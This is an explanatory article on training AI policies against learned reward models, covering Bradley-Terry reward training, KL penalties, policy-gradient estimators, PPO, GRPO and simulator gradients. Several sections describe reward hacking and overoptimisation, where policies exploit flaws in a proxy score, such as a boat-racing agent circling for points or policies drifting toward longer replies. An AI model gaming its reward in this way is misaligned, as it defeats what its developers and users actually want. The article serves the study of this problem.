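# Optimising against learned reward models

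## What is a learned reward model, and what does it mean to optimise one?

A reward model is a neural network that takes an input and a candidate output, such as a question and an answer, and returns a single number for how good the output is. It learns from human judgements, usually comparisons in which a person picked the better of two outputs. Developers then use the number as the objective for a second model, adjusting that model so that its outputs score higher. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is a common step in training language models, and researchers have applied the same idea to image generators and simulated robots.

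The main reason to learn an objective is that nobody can write it down. Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but it is unclear which one. Lambert similarly notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that there is no well-defined loss function for what people like in a language model's reply.

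For summaries, a formula called ROUGE does exist. It counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that ROUGE agreed with human labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from ordinary supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, which is chance, on summaries from their better models. On those better summaries, their learned reward models agreed with labellers a modest 62% of the time.

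The other reason to use a learned reward model is cost, because reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying people to grade it all would be too expensive. Christiano and colleagues collected human feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions and used the reward model to score the rest. They trained a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human time.

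### Three kinds of objective

How an objective can be wrong depends on how it was built. The simplest kind is a formula, or analytic function. The value of (x − 3)² and its slope, 2(x − 3), are exact for every x, including values no one has tried. But a formula can still be a poor goal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) recalls a boat-racing game in which the trained agent circled endlessly to collect power-ups instead of following the track. The game added up the points correctly, but the designers had rewarded the wrong thing.

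A physics-based model is a simulator that numerically solves known physical equations. A computer can only advance the equations in small steps, and it has to simplify events that are hard to compute, such as two hard surfaces colliding. The model's errors come from these approximations and from whatever the equations leave out. An engineer can often check a result by shortening the time step and seeing whether the answer changes. Optimisation can still exploit these errors. Skalse and colleagues cite a simulated running robot, the "half-cheetah", that learned to cartwheel and outdid all earlier performance by so much that it broke the simulator.

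A learned reward model is a very flexible function, with anything from millions to billions of adjustable weights, that training has fitted to a finite set of judgements. It has no underlying equation. The fit may be good close to those examples, but far from them the score is whatever the fitted function happens to give. Stiennon and colleagues attribute the imperfection of their own reward model to its limited capacity and to the small number of comparisons it saw, which came from a fairly narrow range of summaries. Checking a surprising score means going back and asking people, because there is no equivalent of shortening a simulation's time step.

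### Training on comparisons

Each training example consists of an input, an output that a person preferred and an output that the person rejected. Developers collect comparisons rather than scores because labellers struggle to give consistent fine-grained scores (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). In the same paper's synthetic tests, comparisons were almost as useful as absolute scores.

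To turn comparisons into scores, nearly everyone uses a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of output A given input x. The model assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a probability. It maps zero to one half, so if two outputs have equal scores, the model predicts that each will be preferred half the time. Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0. The difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73% of judgements will favour A. Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change the difference, so the prediction stays the same. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins and the absolute level is a convention.

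The offset can even vary from one input to the next, because people only compare outputs for the same input. A 3.0 for a poem and a 2.0 for a medical answer do not show that the poem is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, concludes that developers should judge a reward model by its accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration and its downstream effects, and should not read the raw score as an absolute utility. Developers pick a zero point for convenience; Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. Stretching the scale, unlike shifting it, changes the model's predictions. Doubling scores of 2.0 and 1.0 to 4.0 and 2.0 raises the predicted preference for the higher-scoring output from 73% to 88%, so the size of the gap indicates how lopsided the judgements should be.

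Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices probable. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)),

averaged over the dataset. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. The gradient of this loss contains a weighting factor of one minus the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. That factor is 0.27 when the person chose A and 0.73 when the person chose B, and it falls to about 0.02 once the preferred output leads by 4 points. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the effect as an implicit form of "hard-example mining": pairs that the model already separates with confidence hardly move its weights any more. The pairs that move them most are the ones it ranks the wrong way round.

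The network is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that returns a single number. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe, in which the score comes from the final token of the text, and both training and use discard the network's outputs at every earlier token. This recipe has changed little as models have grown. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) applied the same Bradley-Terry objective to a network of 72 billion parameters and found that one pass over the preference data worked better than several. The mathematics is the same for images, except that each prompt comes with two generated images instead of two replies. Although the training data come in pairs, the finished model can score a single image, which *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) notes is a practical advantage over models that always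 need a second image for comparison.

People often disagree about which output is best. When choosing among four outputs, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labellers only 38% of the time on the sentiment of a text and 46% on summaries. Stiennon and colleagues trained and supervised their labellers much more closely and reached 77% agreement between labellers and researchers, though on choices between two outputs, where guessing gives 50%. Collecting more data of the same kind can average out random disagreement but not systematic errors. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that labellers may prefer a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or a confident answer that is wrong.

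A single score may also be unable to represent human preferences. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on the subject traces the use of one score to a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which guarantees that a utility function exists for anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms. The lecture concludes that human preferences in RLHF obey essentially none of them. They shift during labelling, depend on framing, and can be circular. If most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, no set of three scores can reproduce all three preferences. So even before anyone optimises against it, a reward model can contain errors that no amount of fitting would remove.

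### Two networks and two gradients

The policy is the model that developers train against the reward model. It is a probability distribution over outputs given an input. A language model assigns a probability to each next token, and the probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The proxy reward is the score that training optimises, and the true reward is the quality that the proxy is meant to measure. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) states the goal as maximising the expected true reward, but notes that no one has access to it during training. The paper also counts signals other than learned reward models as proxies, including rule-based checks of a final answer and the verdicts of a second language model acting as judge.

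This procedure uses two different gradients. A gradient lists, for every weight in a network, how fast some quantity changes when that weight changes. Developers first train the reward model on human choices, using the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the reward model's weights. They then train the policy, using the gradient of the expected proxy reward with respect to the policy's weights. In this second stage, no person looks at the outputs and the reward model's weights normally stay fixed, so any error left in the reward model becomes part of the policy's objective.

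Some projects alternate between the stages or run them at the same time. Christiano and colleagues ran both at once, sending clips of the policy's latest behaviour to human judges while the reward model kept learning from their answers. In one version of their experiment, Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times as the policy changed. Even then, each update changes only one network's weights.

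A developer can compute the policy's gradient from the scores of sampled outputs alone or by differentiating through the reward model. A developer can also optimise without a gradient, as in best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score.

### The standard objective

Developers rarely maximise the proxy reward by itself. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. With π for the policy and ρ for the reference policy, the objective is

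average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ ρ),

where the average runs over inputs x and over outputs y that the policy produces.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)], the logarithm of how many times more likely the policy π is to produce an output than the reference policy ρ. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical, and log 2, or 0.69 nats, if every output the policy produces is twice as likely as it was under the reference policy. It is not a true distance, because the divergence from π to ρ generally differs from the divergence from ρ to π, and it violates the triangle inequality. Engineers often call it a distance anyway, and Lambert has corrected himself for doing so.

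The first term of the objective pushes the score up. According to Ziegler and colleagues, the second term, a penalty, keeps some variety in the outputs and keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their experiments on style, it also helped define the task. They asked labellers to judge only the style of a continuation and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. They observe that without a constraint, a policy trained to sound positive would produce incoherent text.

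The coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalises divergence relative to score. The policy that maximises the objective exactly has π(y|x) proportional to ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). If the two earlier outputs, with scores 2.0 and 1.0, are the only possible ones and the reference policy produces each half the time, then with β = 1 the best policy produces the first one 73% of the time, at a divergence of 0.11 nats. With β = 0.1 it produces the first one more than 99.99% of the time, at 0.69 nats. The second policy is what the developers wanted if the reward model was right about the difference in score, but if the difference was a fitting error, the policy reproduces that error almost every time.

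According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use this kind of penalty. Ackermann and colleagues report that some recent projects have dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards, because the penalty slows training and may not improve the result. They warn that dropping it is risky when the reward model is learned.

### When the score and the quality part

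The proxy reward and the true reward typically rise together early in training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the usual name, overoptimisation, to the later stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. Stiennon and colleagues had already optimised against an early reward model so heavily that its scores became anti-correlated with people's preferences.

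Reward hacking is behaviour in which the policy gets a high proxy reward by doing something the designers did not want. People use the term loosely, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists reward gaming, specification gaming and reward overoptimisation among the synonyms and near-synonyms.

Reward hacking has been surprisingly hard to define formally. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if one policy can have a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than another. In their example, a robot should clean three rooms, each worth 1 point of true reward. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, then cleaning the attic alone earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the other two rooms earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. Switching from those two rooms to the attic would therefore raise the robot's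 proxy reward while lowering its true reward. If the proxy instead gives 1 point for each of two rooms, no such reversal is possible.

That second case depends on the robot having only a few fixed plans. When Skalse and colleagues allowed every policy, including those that choose actions at random, with any probabilities, they proved that a proxy is safe from reversals only in trivial cases, such as a constant reward or one that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. By this standard, practically every reward model is hackable. They concede that the standard is conservative, since it counts a reversal between two policies even if training would never reach either.

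Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a definition closer to practice. They require a proxy to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and they say reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. The correlation requirement excludes objectives that were never reasonable proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Because the true reward must fall below the base policy's, the definition is narrower than Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation, which also covers a policy whose true reward has passed its peak but is still above that level.

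Their definition suits learned rewards well because the comparisons used to train a reward model often come from the same policy that is then optimised against it. Fitting the reward model well ensures the correlation on the initial policy's outputs, but gives much less assurance of it on the optimised policy's outputs.

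## How does a reward score become a change in the policy's weights?

To train a policy, developers need to know whether slightly increasing each of its weights, which may number in the billions, would raise or lower the average score. They can't compute that average exactly because it covers every output the policy could produce, so they estimate its gradient from a sample of outputs in one of two ways. The score-function gradient needs only the reward model's scores for the sampled outputs. The pathwise gradient also needs the reward model's slope, which is how fast the score would change if the output changed slightly.

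### The score-function gradient

For a fixed input, the policy gives each output y a probability π(y), and the reward model gives it a score r(y). The average score is the sum of π(y) · r(y) over all outputs. The reward model stays fixed, so changing the policy's weights changes only the probabilities. The gradient of the average score is therefore the sum of r(y) · ∇π(y) over all outputs, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's weights.

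That sum still runs over every possible output. But the gradient of a logarithm is ∇log π = ∇π / π, so ∇π(y) equals π(y) · ∇log π(y), and substituting this gives

gradient = average of r(y) · ∇log π(y),

where the average runs over outputs that the policy itself produces. To estimate it, a developer samples some outputs and scores them. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing a network's gradients layer by layer, then gives the gradient of each output's log-probability, and the developer multiplies that gradient by the output's score. Ronald Williams published the method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

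The derivation assumes the reward does not depend on the policy's weights, as *REAL* (2026) points out. A frozen reward model meets that condition. The KL penalty does depend on the policy's weights, but the extra term this adds to the gradient averages to zero, so developers can subtract the penalty from the score and treat the result as the reward.

A language model computes the probability of each possible next token from raw numbers called logits, one for each token. The gradient of the sampled token's log-probability is one minus its probability for its own logit, and the negative of the token's probability for every other logit. Suppose the policy gives "good" a probability of 0.6, "fine" 0.3 and "great" 0.1, and samples "fine". The gradient is then +0.7 for the logit of "fine", −0.6 for that of "good" and −0.1 for that of "great". A positive score makes "fine" more likely at the expense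 of the other two words, and a negative score does the reverse. Backpropagation then uses the gradient for the logits to compute the gradient for the weights, which determines how they change.

The log-probability of a whole reply is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the same score multiplies the gradient of every token's log-probability. If a 500-token answer gets a low score because of one false sentence, that score also counts against every token in its correct sentences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this difficulty, known as credit assignment, as an active research problem for language models.

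Another problem arises when all the scores have the same sign. If two replies score 7 and 8, the formula pushes both up, and the policy improves only because the better reply gets a slightly larger push. Developers therefore subtract a baseline b from the score and multiply by r(y) − b, which researchers call the advantage. With a baseline of 7.5, the reply that scored 7 becomes less likely and the one that scored 8 more likely. The average gradient doesn't change, because the subtracted term averages to b times the sum of the probabilities' gradients, and that sum is zero because probabilities always sum to one. The baseline may depend on the input, but not on the output whose score it corrects.

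A common baseline is the mean score of several replies to the same prompt. It also cancels the arbitrary offset that Bradley-Terry training can leave in each prompt's scores. If four replies score 1, 2, 2 and 5, the mean is 2.5, and the best reply gets an advantage of 2.5. Strictly, the baseline should not depend on the reply being scored, but this mean includes that reply's own score. A leave-one-out baseline uses only the other three replies, whose mean is 1.67, so the best reply's advantage is 3.33. The formulas in *RLAX* (2025), which describes a large-scale training system, show that the first advantage is always a constant fraction of the second, three quarters for a group of four, so the average gradient points in the same direction.

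### The pathwise gradient

The pathwise gradient, also known as the reparameterisation trick, starts by separating the randomness from the weights. Instead of saying that the policy draws an output a from some distribution, one writes a as a fixed function of the weights and of a noise variable ε. A normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ becomes a = μ + σε, with ε drawn from a standard normal distribution. The distribution of ε does not depend on the weights, so the gradient can move inside the average:

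gradient = average of (slope of r at a) · (gradient of a with respect to the weights).

Backpropagation uses the chain rule to carry the gradient of the score back through the reward model to the policy's output, and then through the policy to its weights.

The pathwise gradient gets much more information from each sample. A score is one number however large the output is, while a single backward pass through the reward model gives a slope for every number in the output, such as every pixel value of an image. The method requires the reward to be differentiable in the output and the output to vary continuously with the weights. The estimate is unbiased (correct on average) if the reward is continuous, but jumps in the reward can bias it (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026, *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*).

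### A worked example

For example, a policy might produce a single number a, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ = 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The reward is −(a − 3)², which is highest at a = 3, and the only trainable weight is μ. The average reward is −(μ − 3)² − 0.25, which is −4.25 at the start. Its gradient with respect to μ is −2(μ − 3) = 4, so a good estimator of this gradient should average 4.

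With a = 1 + 0.5ε, the reward works out as −4 + 2ε − 0.25ε². The gradient of the log-probability of a normal distribution with respect to its mean is (a − μ) / σ², which here is 2ε. The score-function estimate from one sample is the product of the two:

−8ε + 4ε² − 0.5ε³.

For a standard normal variable, ε and ε³ average zero and ε² averages one, so the estimate averages 4. The term −8ε adds a lot of noise without changing that average. It comes from the constant −4 in the reward, and subtracting a baseline of −4 removes it. That baseline is the reward at the policy's mean, the kind of baseline Onoda and colleagues use in their experiments.

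The pathwise estimate is the slope of the reward, −2(a − 3), times the gradient of a with respect to μ, which is 1, giving 4 − ε.

| | Score-function, no baseline | Score-function, baseline −4 | Pathwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample a = 1.5 (ε = 1) | −4.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Sample a = 0.5 (ε = −1) | 12.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Average over all samples | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Variance per sample | about 124 | about 36 | 1 |

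The sample at 1.5 is closer to the target than the mean is, but without a baseline its gradient estimate has the wrong sign, because its reward is −2.25 and any negative reward makes the sampled output less likely. The policy would still learn, because the sample at 0.5 has a worse reward and produces a stronger update in the opposite direction, but it would need many samples for the average update to be reliable. Averaging n samples divides the variance by n, so matching the precision of a single pathwise sample takes about 124 samples without a baseline, or 36 with one.

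A better constant would hardly help, since the best one leaves a variance of 33.5. The gap also widens as the policy's standard deviation shrinks. At 0.1 instead of 0.5, the three variances are about 1,656, 32 and 0.04.

### Errors in the reward

Suppose that the reward used so far, −(a − 3)², is only a proxy, and that people like a = 0.5 best, so the true reward is −(a − 0.5)². The true gradient at μ = 1 is then −1, so the policy should lower its mean. Both estimators still average 4. More samples bring the score-function estimate closer to 4, and the pathwise estimate is close to 4 even with few samples.

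The size of the mistake follows from the score-function formula. Write e(y) for the reward model's error on output y, the proxy reward minus the true reward. The gradient of the average proxy reward minus the gradient of the average true reward is

gradient error = average of e(y) · ∇log π(y).

In the example, the reward error is 5a − 8.75 and the gradient error is 5, the difference between 4 and −1. The constant −8.75 drops out for the same reason a baseline does. A reward model could overrate every reply to a prompt by ten points without affecting the policy. A much smaller error does harm if it varies with something the policy can change. If the reward model has learned labellers' preference for long answers, part of each update pushes the policy towards longer replies. Sampling more replies does not cancel that push, because a frozen reward model makes the same error each time it scores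 the same reply.

The pathwise gradient has the same average error wherever both estimators are unbiased. Onoda and colleagues use "unbiased" to mean unbiased for the objective inside the simulation, and they treat the mismatch between simulation and reality as a separate problem. Similarly, with a reward model, "unbiased" means unbiased for the proxy reward, and the proxy's own errors are a separate problem. A less noisy gradient lets a developer take larger steps with fewer samples, and so raise the proxy reward faster, but it doesn't show where the proxy is wrong.

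### What PPO and GRPO add

In its plain form, REINFORCE uses each batch of outputs for one update and then discards it, because the formula averages over outputs of the current policy. Generating text is expensive, so developers would like to take several steps on the same batch. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) calls the most widely used method in RLHF, makes this safer. It tracks the ratio ρ between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that generated the batch. In the form that *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2025) gives for language models, PPO maximises the average of

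min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − δ, 1 + δ) · A),

where A is the token's advantage and clip holds the ratio between two limits. With δ = 0.2, a token that had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage stops receiving any push once its probability passes 0.12. If its advantage is negative, the push stops below 0.08. The minimum ensures that a token that has moved in the wrong direction still gets pushed back.

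These limits apply to one batch at a time, and each new batch starts from the updated policy. Clipping therefore doesn't keep the policy near its starting point over a long run, which is what the KL penalty is meant to do.

PPO's baseline comes from a value network, which developers train to predict an unfinished reply's final score. Generalised advantage estimation uses these predictions to calculate a separate advantage for each token, which eases the credit-assignment problem. However, the value network is another large network to train, and its predictions can be wrong.

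Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced by DeepSeek in 2024, does not use PPO's value network. It samples a group of replies to each prompt and computes each reply's advantage as its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a reply gets the same advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and, in its original form, a KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues use a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation and makes a single update per batch. They note that their method then reduces to REINFORCE with the group's mean as the baseline.

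Dividing by the standard deviation discards the scale of the differences between scores. Two replies that score 2.00 and 2.02 receive the same advantages as two that score 1 and 3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.02 means that people would prefer the higher-scoring reply 50.5% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. A group whose scores differ only by the learned model's fitting error can therefore change the policy as much as a group in which one reply is clearly better.

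Both algorithms change how the policy responds to the scores without changing the scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) lists PPO, GRPO and a leave-one-out version of REINFORCE as ways to maximise a proxy reward.

### Why text training mostly uses scores alone

A language model outputs discrete tokens, with no intermediate values between them. If a developer holds the sampling noise fixed and changes a weight slightly, the policy almost always produces the same token and occasionally switches to a different one. The slope of the output with respect to the weights is therefore zero or undefined, so the chain rule can't provide a useful gradient through the sampled tokens. The score-function gradient avoids this problem by differentiating the probability of a token, which changes smoothly with the weights.

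The score-function gradient is also convenient because it doesn't require differentiating the source of the score, which can be a reward model, a unit test, a mathematical verifier or another language model acting as judge. The policy and the reward model can also use different tokenizers. The pathwise gradient rules out most of this, and it needs extra memory for the backward pass through the reward model.

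Developers can still open the pathwise route by replacing each token with a continuous stand-in. The usual tool, Gumbel-softmax, builds on an exact fact about sampling. If one adds independent noise from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the largest total, every token comes up with precisely its original probability. This writes the token as a function of weights and noise, as the pathwise gradient requires. Only the step of picking the largest total has no useful slope. Gumbel-softmax replaces it with a smooth version,

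share of token i = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ) / τ), divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens,

where pᵢ is the token's probability, gᵢ is its noise and τ is a temperature.

Suppose the noise for "good", "fine" and "great", which had probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 earlier, is 0.2, 1.1 and 0.5. Adding the noise to the log probabilities gives −0.31, −0.10 and −1.80, so exact sampling would pick "fine". At a temperature of 1, Gumbel-softmax returns 41% "good", 50% "fine" and 9% "great". At 0.1 it returns 11%, 89% and almost nothing. Lower temperatures give outputs closer to real tokens, but *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) notes that they typically lead to vanishing or ill-conditioned gradients. Higher temperatures give well-behaved gradients, but of a more relaxed objective than the one the developer wanted.

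A reward model looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, a list of numbers. A blend of three tokens at 41%, 50% and 9% becomes a weighted average of their embeddings, which generally matches no entry in the table and so corresponds to no real text. People judged only real text, so the reward model's training did not constrain its scores for such blends. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) measures the problem as the distance from the blended embedding to the nearest real one. This distance grows when the policy is unsure which token to use.

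The straight-through estimator is a partial remedy. The reward model scores the real sampled token, and the backward pass treats the input as if it had been the blend. The score is now valid, but the gradient is computed at one point and applied at another. For a text policy, the pathwise gradient is therefore no longer an unbiased estimate even of the gradient of the average proxy reward, and the relaxation's error adds to the reward model's own.

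*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how the straight-through gradient relates to REINFORCE. At each position, the straight-through gradient amounts to an average over the whole vocabulary of each token's estimated advantage times the gradient of its log-probability. The estimate assumes that the reward model is linear around the sampled reply, so a candidate token's advantage is the slope at the sampled token times the difference between the candidate's embedding and the average embedding. REINFORCE uses a real score for each reply it samples but has no information about the alternatives. The straight-through gradient uses an estimate for every alternative, tens of thousands of them at each position, but these are only as accurate as the linear approximation. Swapping one token for another is a jump between embeddings,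 and a reward model need not be close to linear over that distance.

### Recent results

In *Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them* (2023), Feng, Yang and colleagues had already used Gumbel-softmax this way for dialogue systems that book tickets or look up restaurants. They warned that the noise of REINFORCE could make training diverge with a vocabulary of more than 30,000 tokens, so they sent gradients through their learned reward instead. *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization* applies the same approach to other discrete sequences, in the design of DNA and proteins.

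*GRADE* (Nel, 2026) provides the most direct comparison for a language model. It trained a four-billion-parameter model to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward model was a sentiment classifier built on the same network, so the two shared a vocabulary. On held-out reviews, Gumbel-softmax with the straight-through estimator reached an average reward of 0.763, against 0.617 for REINFORCE and 0.510 for PPO. Its gradients had a standard deviation of 0.003, against 0.050 for REINFORCE.

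The experiment is small, with 250 training steps and continuations of at most 64 tokens, and only the reward model used in training scored the results. The straight-through policy also ended at a KL divergence of about 10 to 12 from the reference model, while the REINFORCE policy stayed near zero. So the comparison supports the claim that pathwise gradients raise the proxy reward in fewer steps, but it does not show whether the reviews were any better.

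Without the straight-through step, the reward was only 0.590 and the gradients became unstable, with a standard deviation of 68. Nel attributes this to the mismatch between soft and real tokens. When training stopped, the temperature had fallen only from 2.0 to about 1.8, instead of the scheduled 0.5. The reward model was therefore scoring heavily blended inputs throughout, which may explain part of the failure.

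Tejaswi and colleagues did use an independent judge, in work on diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked text and fill in the positions over many rounds. In each round, their method uses the reward model's gradient to adjust the probabilities at the still-masked positions. The reward model receives an input close to the blended embedding where the language model is confident, and close to the sampled token where the language model is unsure.

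On one set of prompts, the best of four texts produced this way had a reward of 5.70, against 5.11 for ordinary best-of-four sampling. A separate judge model with 72 billion parameters scored the two methods almost the same, at 4.04 and 4.02. The judge's scores differed more on another set of prompts (4.22 against 3.74) when the sampling temperature was low, which leaves ordinary best-of-four little variety to choose from. When the researchers took more than four gradient steps per round, the judge's score collapsed, which they interpreted as overoptimisation.

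The language model was also trained to make the guided texts more likely. In this scheme, the reward gradient affects the weights only through the training data. After the same number of steps, the average reward was up to 0.90 higher than with a version of GRPO for diffusion models. However, the method was faster in elapsed time in only one of four settings, because each backward pass through the reward model adds computation.

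Some recent methods use soft tokens without the pathwise gradient, so they need only the reward's value and not its gradient. *SofT-GRPO* (Zheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lets a model reason in blended embeddings and rewards it only for a correct final answer. The density of its Gumbel noise is known, so it can compute a log-probability for each soft token and apply GRPO as usual. Average accuracy on a single attempt was just 0.13 points higher than with GRPO on ordinary tokens, and the chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts was 2.19 points higher. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) does the same with Gaussian noise and REINFORCE.

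Hu and colleagues combine the two gradients. Their method runs GRPO and keeps each reply's advantage, including its sign, but redistributes it among the reply's tokens. A single backward pass through the reward model estimates whether GRPO's upcoming change to each token's probability would raise or lower the score. Tokens with a more favourable estimate get a larger share of the advantage, up to four times the average. The method requires the policy and the reward model to use the same tokens, and it increased total computing time by 6% to 9%.

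The method was tested on four starting models. For a 14-billion-parameter model without the developer's instruction tuning, the win rate against reference answers on the AlpacaEval benchmark rose from 37% with plain GRPO to 50%. When the same token weights were shuffled randomly among the tokens, the win rate fell to 33%, so the gain depended on which tokens got the larger weights. For the instruction-tuned version of the same model, the win rate rose only from 72.8% to 73.7%. That 0.9-point gain is within the method's spread of 1.6 points across three runs, and the paper reports no spread for GRPO.

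## When are the gradients of a physics-based model reliable?

Computing a pathwise gradient requires differentiating the function that produces the score. Many physics-based models are differentiable, as reward models are, and engineers use their gradients to train robot controllers and design structures. Because people wrote these models' equations, engineers can usually work out why a gradient is wrong, which is much harder with a learned reward.

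### Differentiating a simulation

A simulator advances the state of a system, such as its positions and velocities, one small time step at a time. Write s for the state, a for the action (for example, the forces from a robot's motors) and f for the code that carries out one step:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)).

The final state comes from applying f repeatedly, so the chain rule gives its derivative with respect to any earlier action. Automatic differentiation, the technique behind backpropagation, computes this derivative from the code for f.

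One of the test tasks of Deng (2026), in *Backpropagating Through Simulation*, is a mass that slides along a line. With a time step of 0.1, each step computes

new velocity = 0.95 · velocity + 0.1 · force,
new position = position + 0.1 · new velocity.

Suppose the mass moves for two steps, and a developer wants to know how one extra unit of force in either step would change its final position. An extra unit in the second step adds 0.1 to the velocity, which adds 0.01 to the position. An extra unit in the first step also adds 0.1 to the velocity and 0.01 to the position, but 95% of the added velocity remains in the second step and adds another 0.0095, for a total of 0.0195.

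The efficient way to do this for a long simulation is to start at the end and work backwards. The adjoint λ(t) is the derivative of the objective with respect to the state at time t. If the objective depends only on the final state, then

λ(t) = λ(t+1) · ∂f/∂s(t), and the derivative for action a(t) is λ(t+1) · ∂f/∂a(t).

A single backward pass gives the derivative with respect to every action and, through the actions, every weight of the policy. Changing one input at a time and rerunning the simulation would take one run per input. The drawback of the backward pass is memory use, because it needs the states from the forward pass, which the program has to store or recompute. Engineers can also derive adjoint equations from the physics by hand and solve them numerically, which gives nearly the same derivatives when the steps are small.

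The derivative of 0.0195 is exact for the program, but solving the underlying equation of motion exactly gives 0.0144. Shortening the time step to 0.01 gives 0.0149, so for smooth motion the derivative approaches the right value as the trajectory does.

### Collisions

Shorter time steps may not improve the gradients for collisions. In *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control*, Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2025) consider a point mass that moves towards a surface at a speed of 1, without gravity, and bounces straight back. If it starts slightly higher, it hits the surface later and has less time to rise again. Raising the starting height therefore lowers the final height by the same amount, so the true derivative is −1.

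A simple program reverses the velocity at the first time step after the mass reaches the surface. A tiny increase in the starting height usually doesn't change which step that is, so the final height increases by the same amount and the computed derivative is +1. The final height drops only when the bounce moves to the next step, and it drops by the distance the mass covers in two steps. Plotted against the starting height, the final height is a sawtooth that falls overall but rises along every tooth. Shorter steps make the teeth smaller, but their slope stays at +1, so the gradient has the wrong sign at every step size. *Exact Collision Gradients for Ellipsoids in Differentiable Simulation* (2026) cites a general result by Stewart and Anitescu from 2010 that, for differential equations with such discontinuities, the gradients need not converge to the true ones even when the trajectories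 do.

One remedy is to calculate the moment of impact and split the time step there. Another is to soften the collision. Penalty-based simulators such as MuJoCo, which is widely used in robotics, let bodies overlap slightly and push them apart with a force that grows with the overlap. With softened collisions, shorter steps correct the gradient, but a realistically hard contact needs a very steep force and very short steps. Paulus and colleagues shorten the steps only where the estimated error is large. On a bouncing cube, this reduced the gradient error by several orders of magnitude for the same computation.

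A correct gradient can also be useless. If a billiard shot misses a second ball, a slightly different shot misses it too, so the gradient of that ball's final position with respect to the shot is zero. Paulus and colleagues add weak artificial forces between bodies that do not touch, but only in the backward pass, just as the straight-through estimator uses soft tokens only in the backward pass. In the forward pass, the artificial forces would make a four-legged robot hover above the ground.

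### Jumps and steep slopes

Averaging over many random samples does not correct the pathwise gradient if the reward jumps. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with a step function. For example, suppose a robot throws a ball at a wall and earns a reward of 1 if the ball clears it and 0 otherwise. The policy draws the strength of the throw from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the ball clears the wall if the strength is above zero. With a mean of zero, half of the throws succeed. Raising the mean to 0.1 increases the success rate to 58%, so the true gradient is about 0.8.

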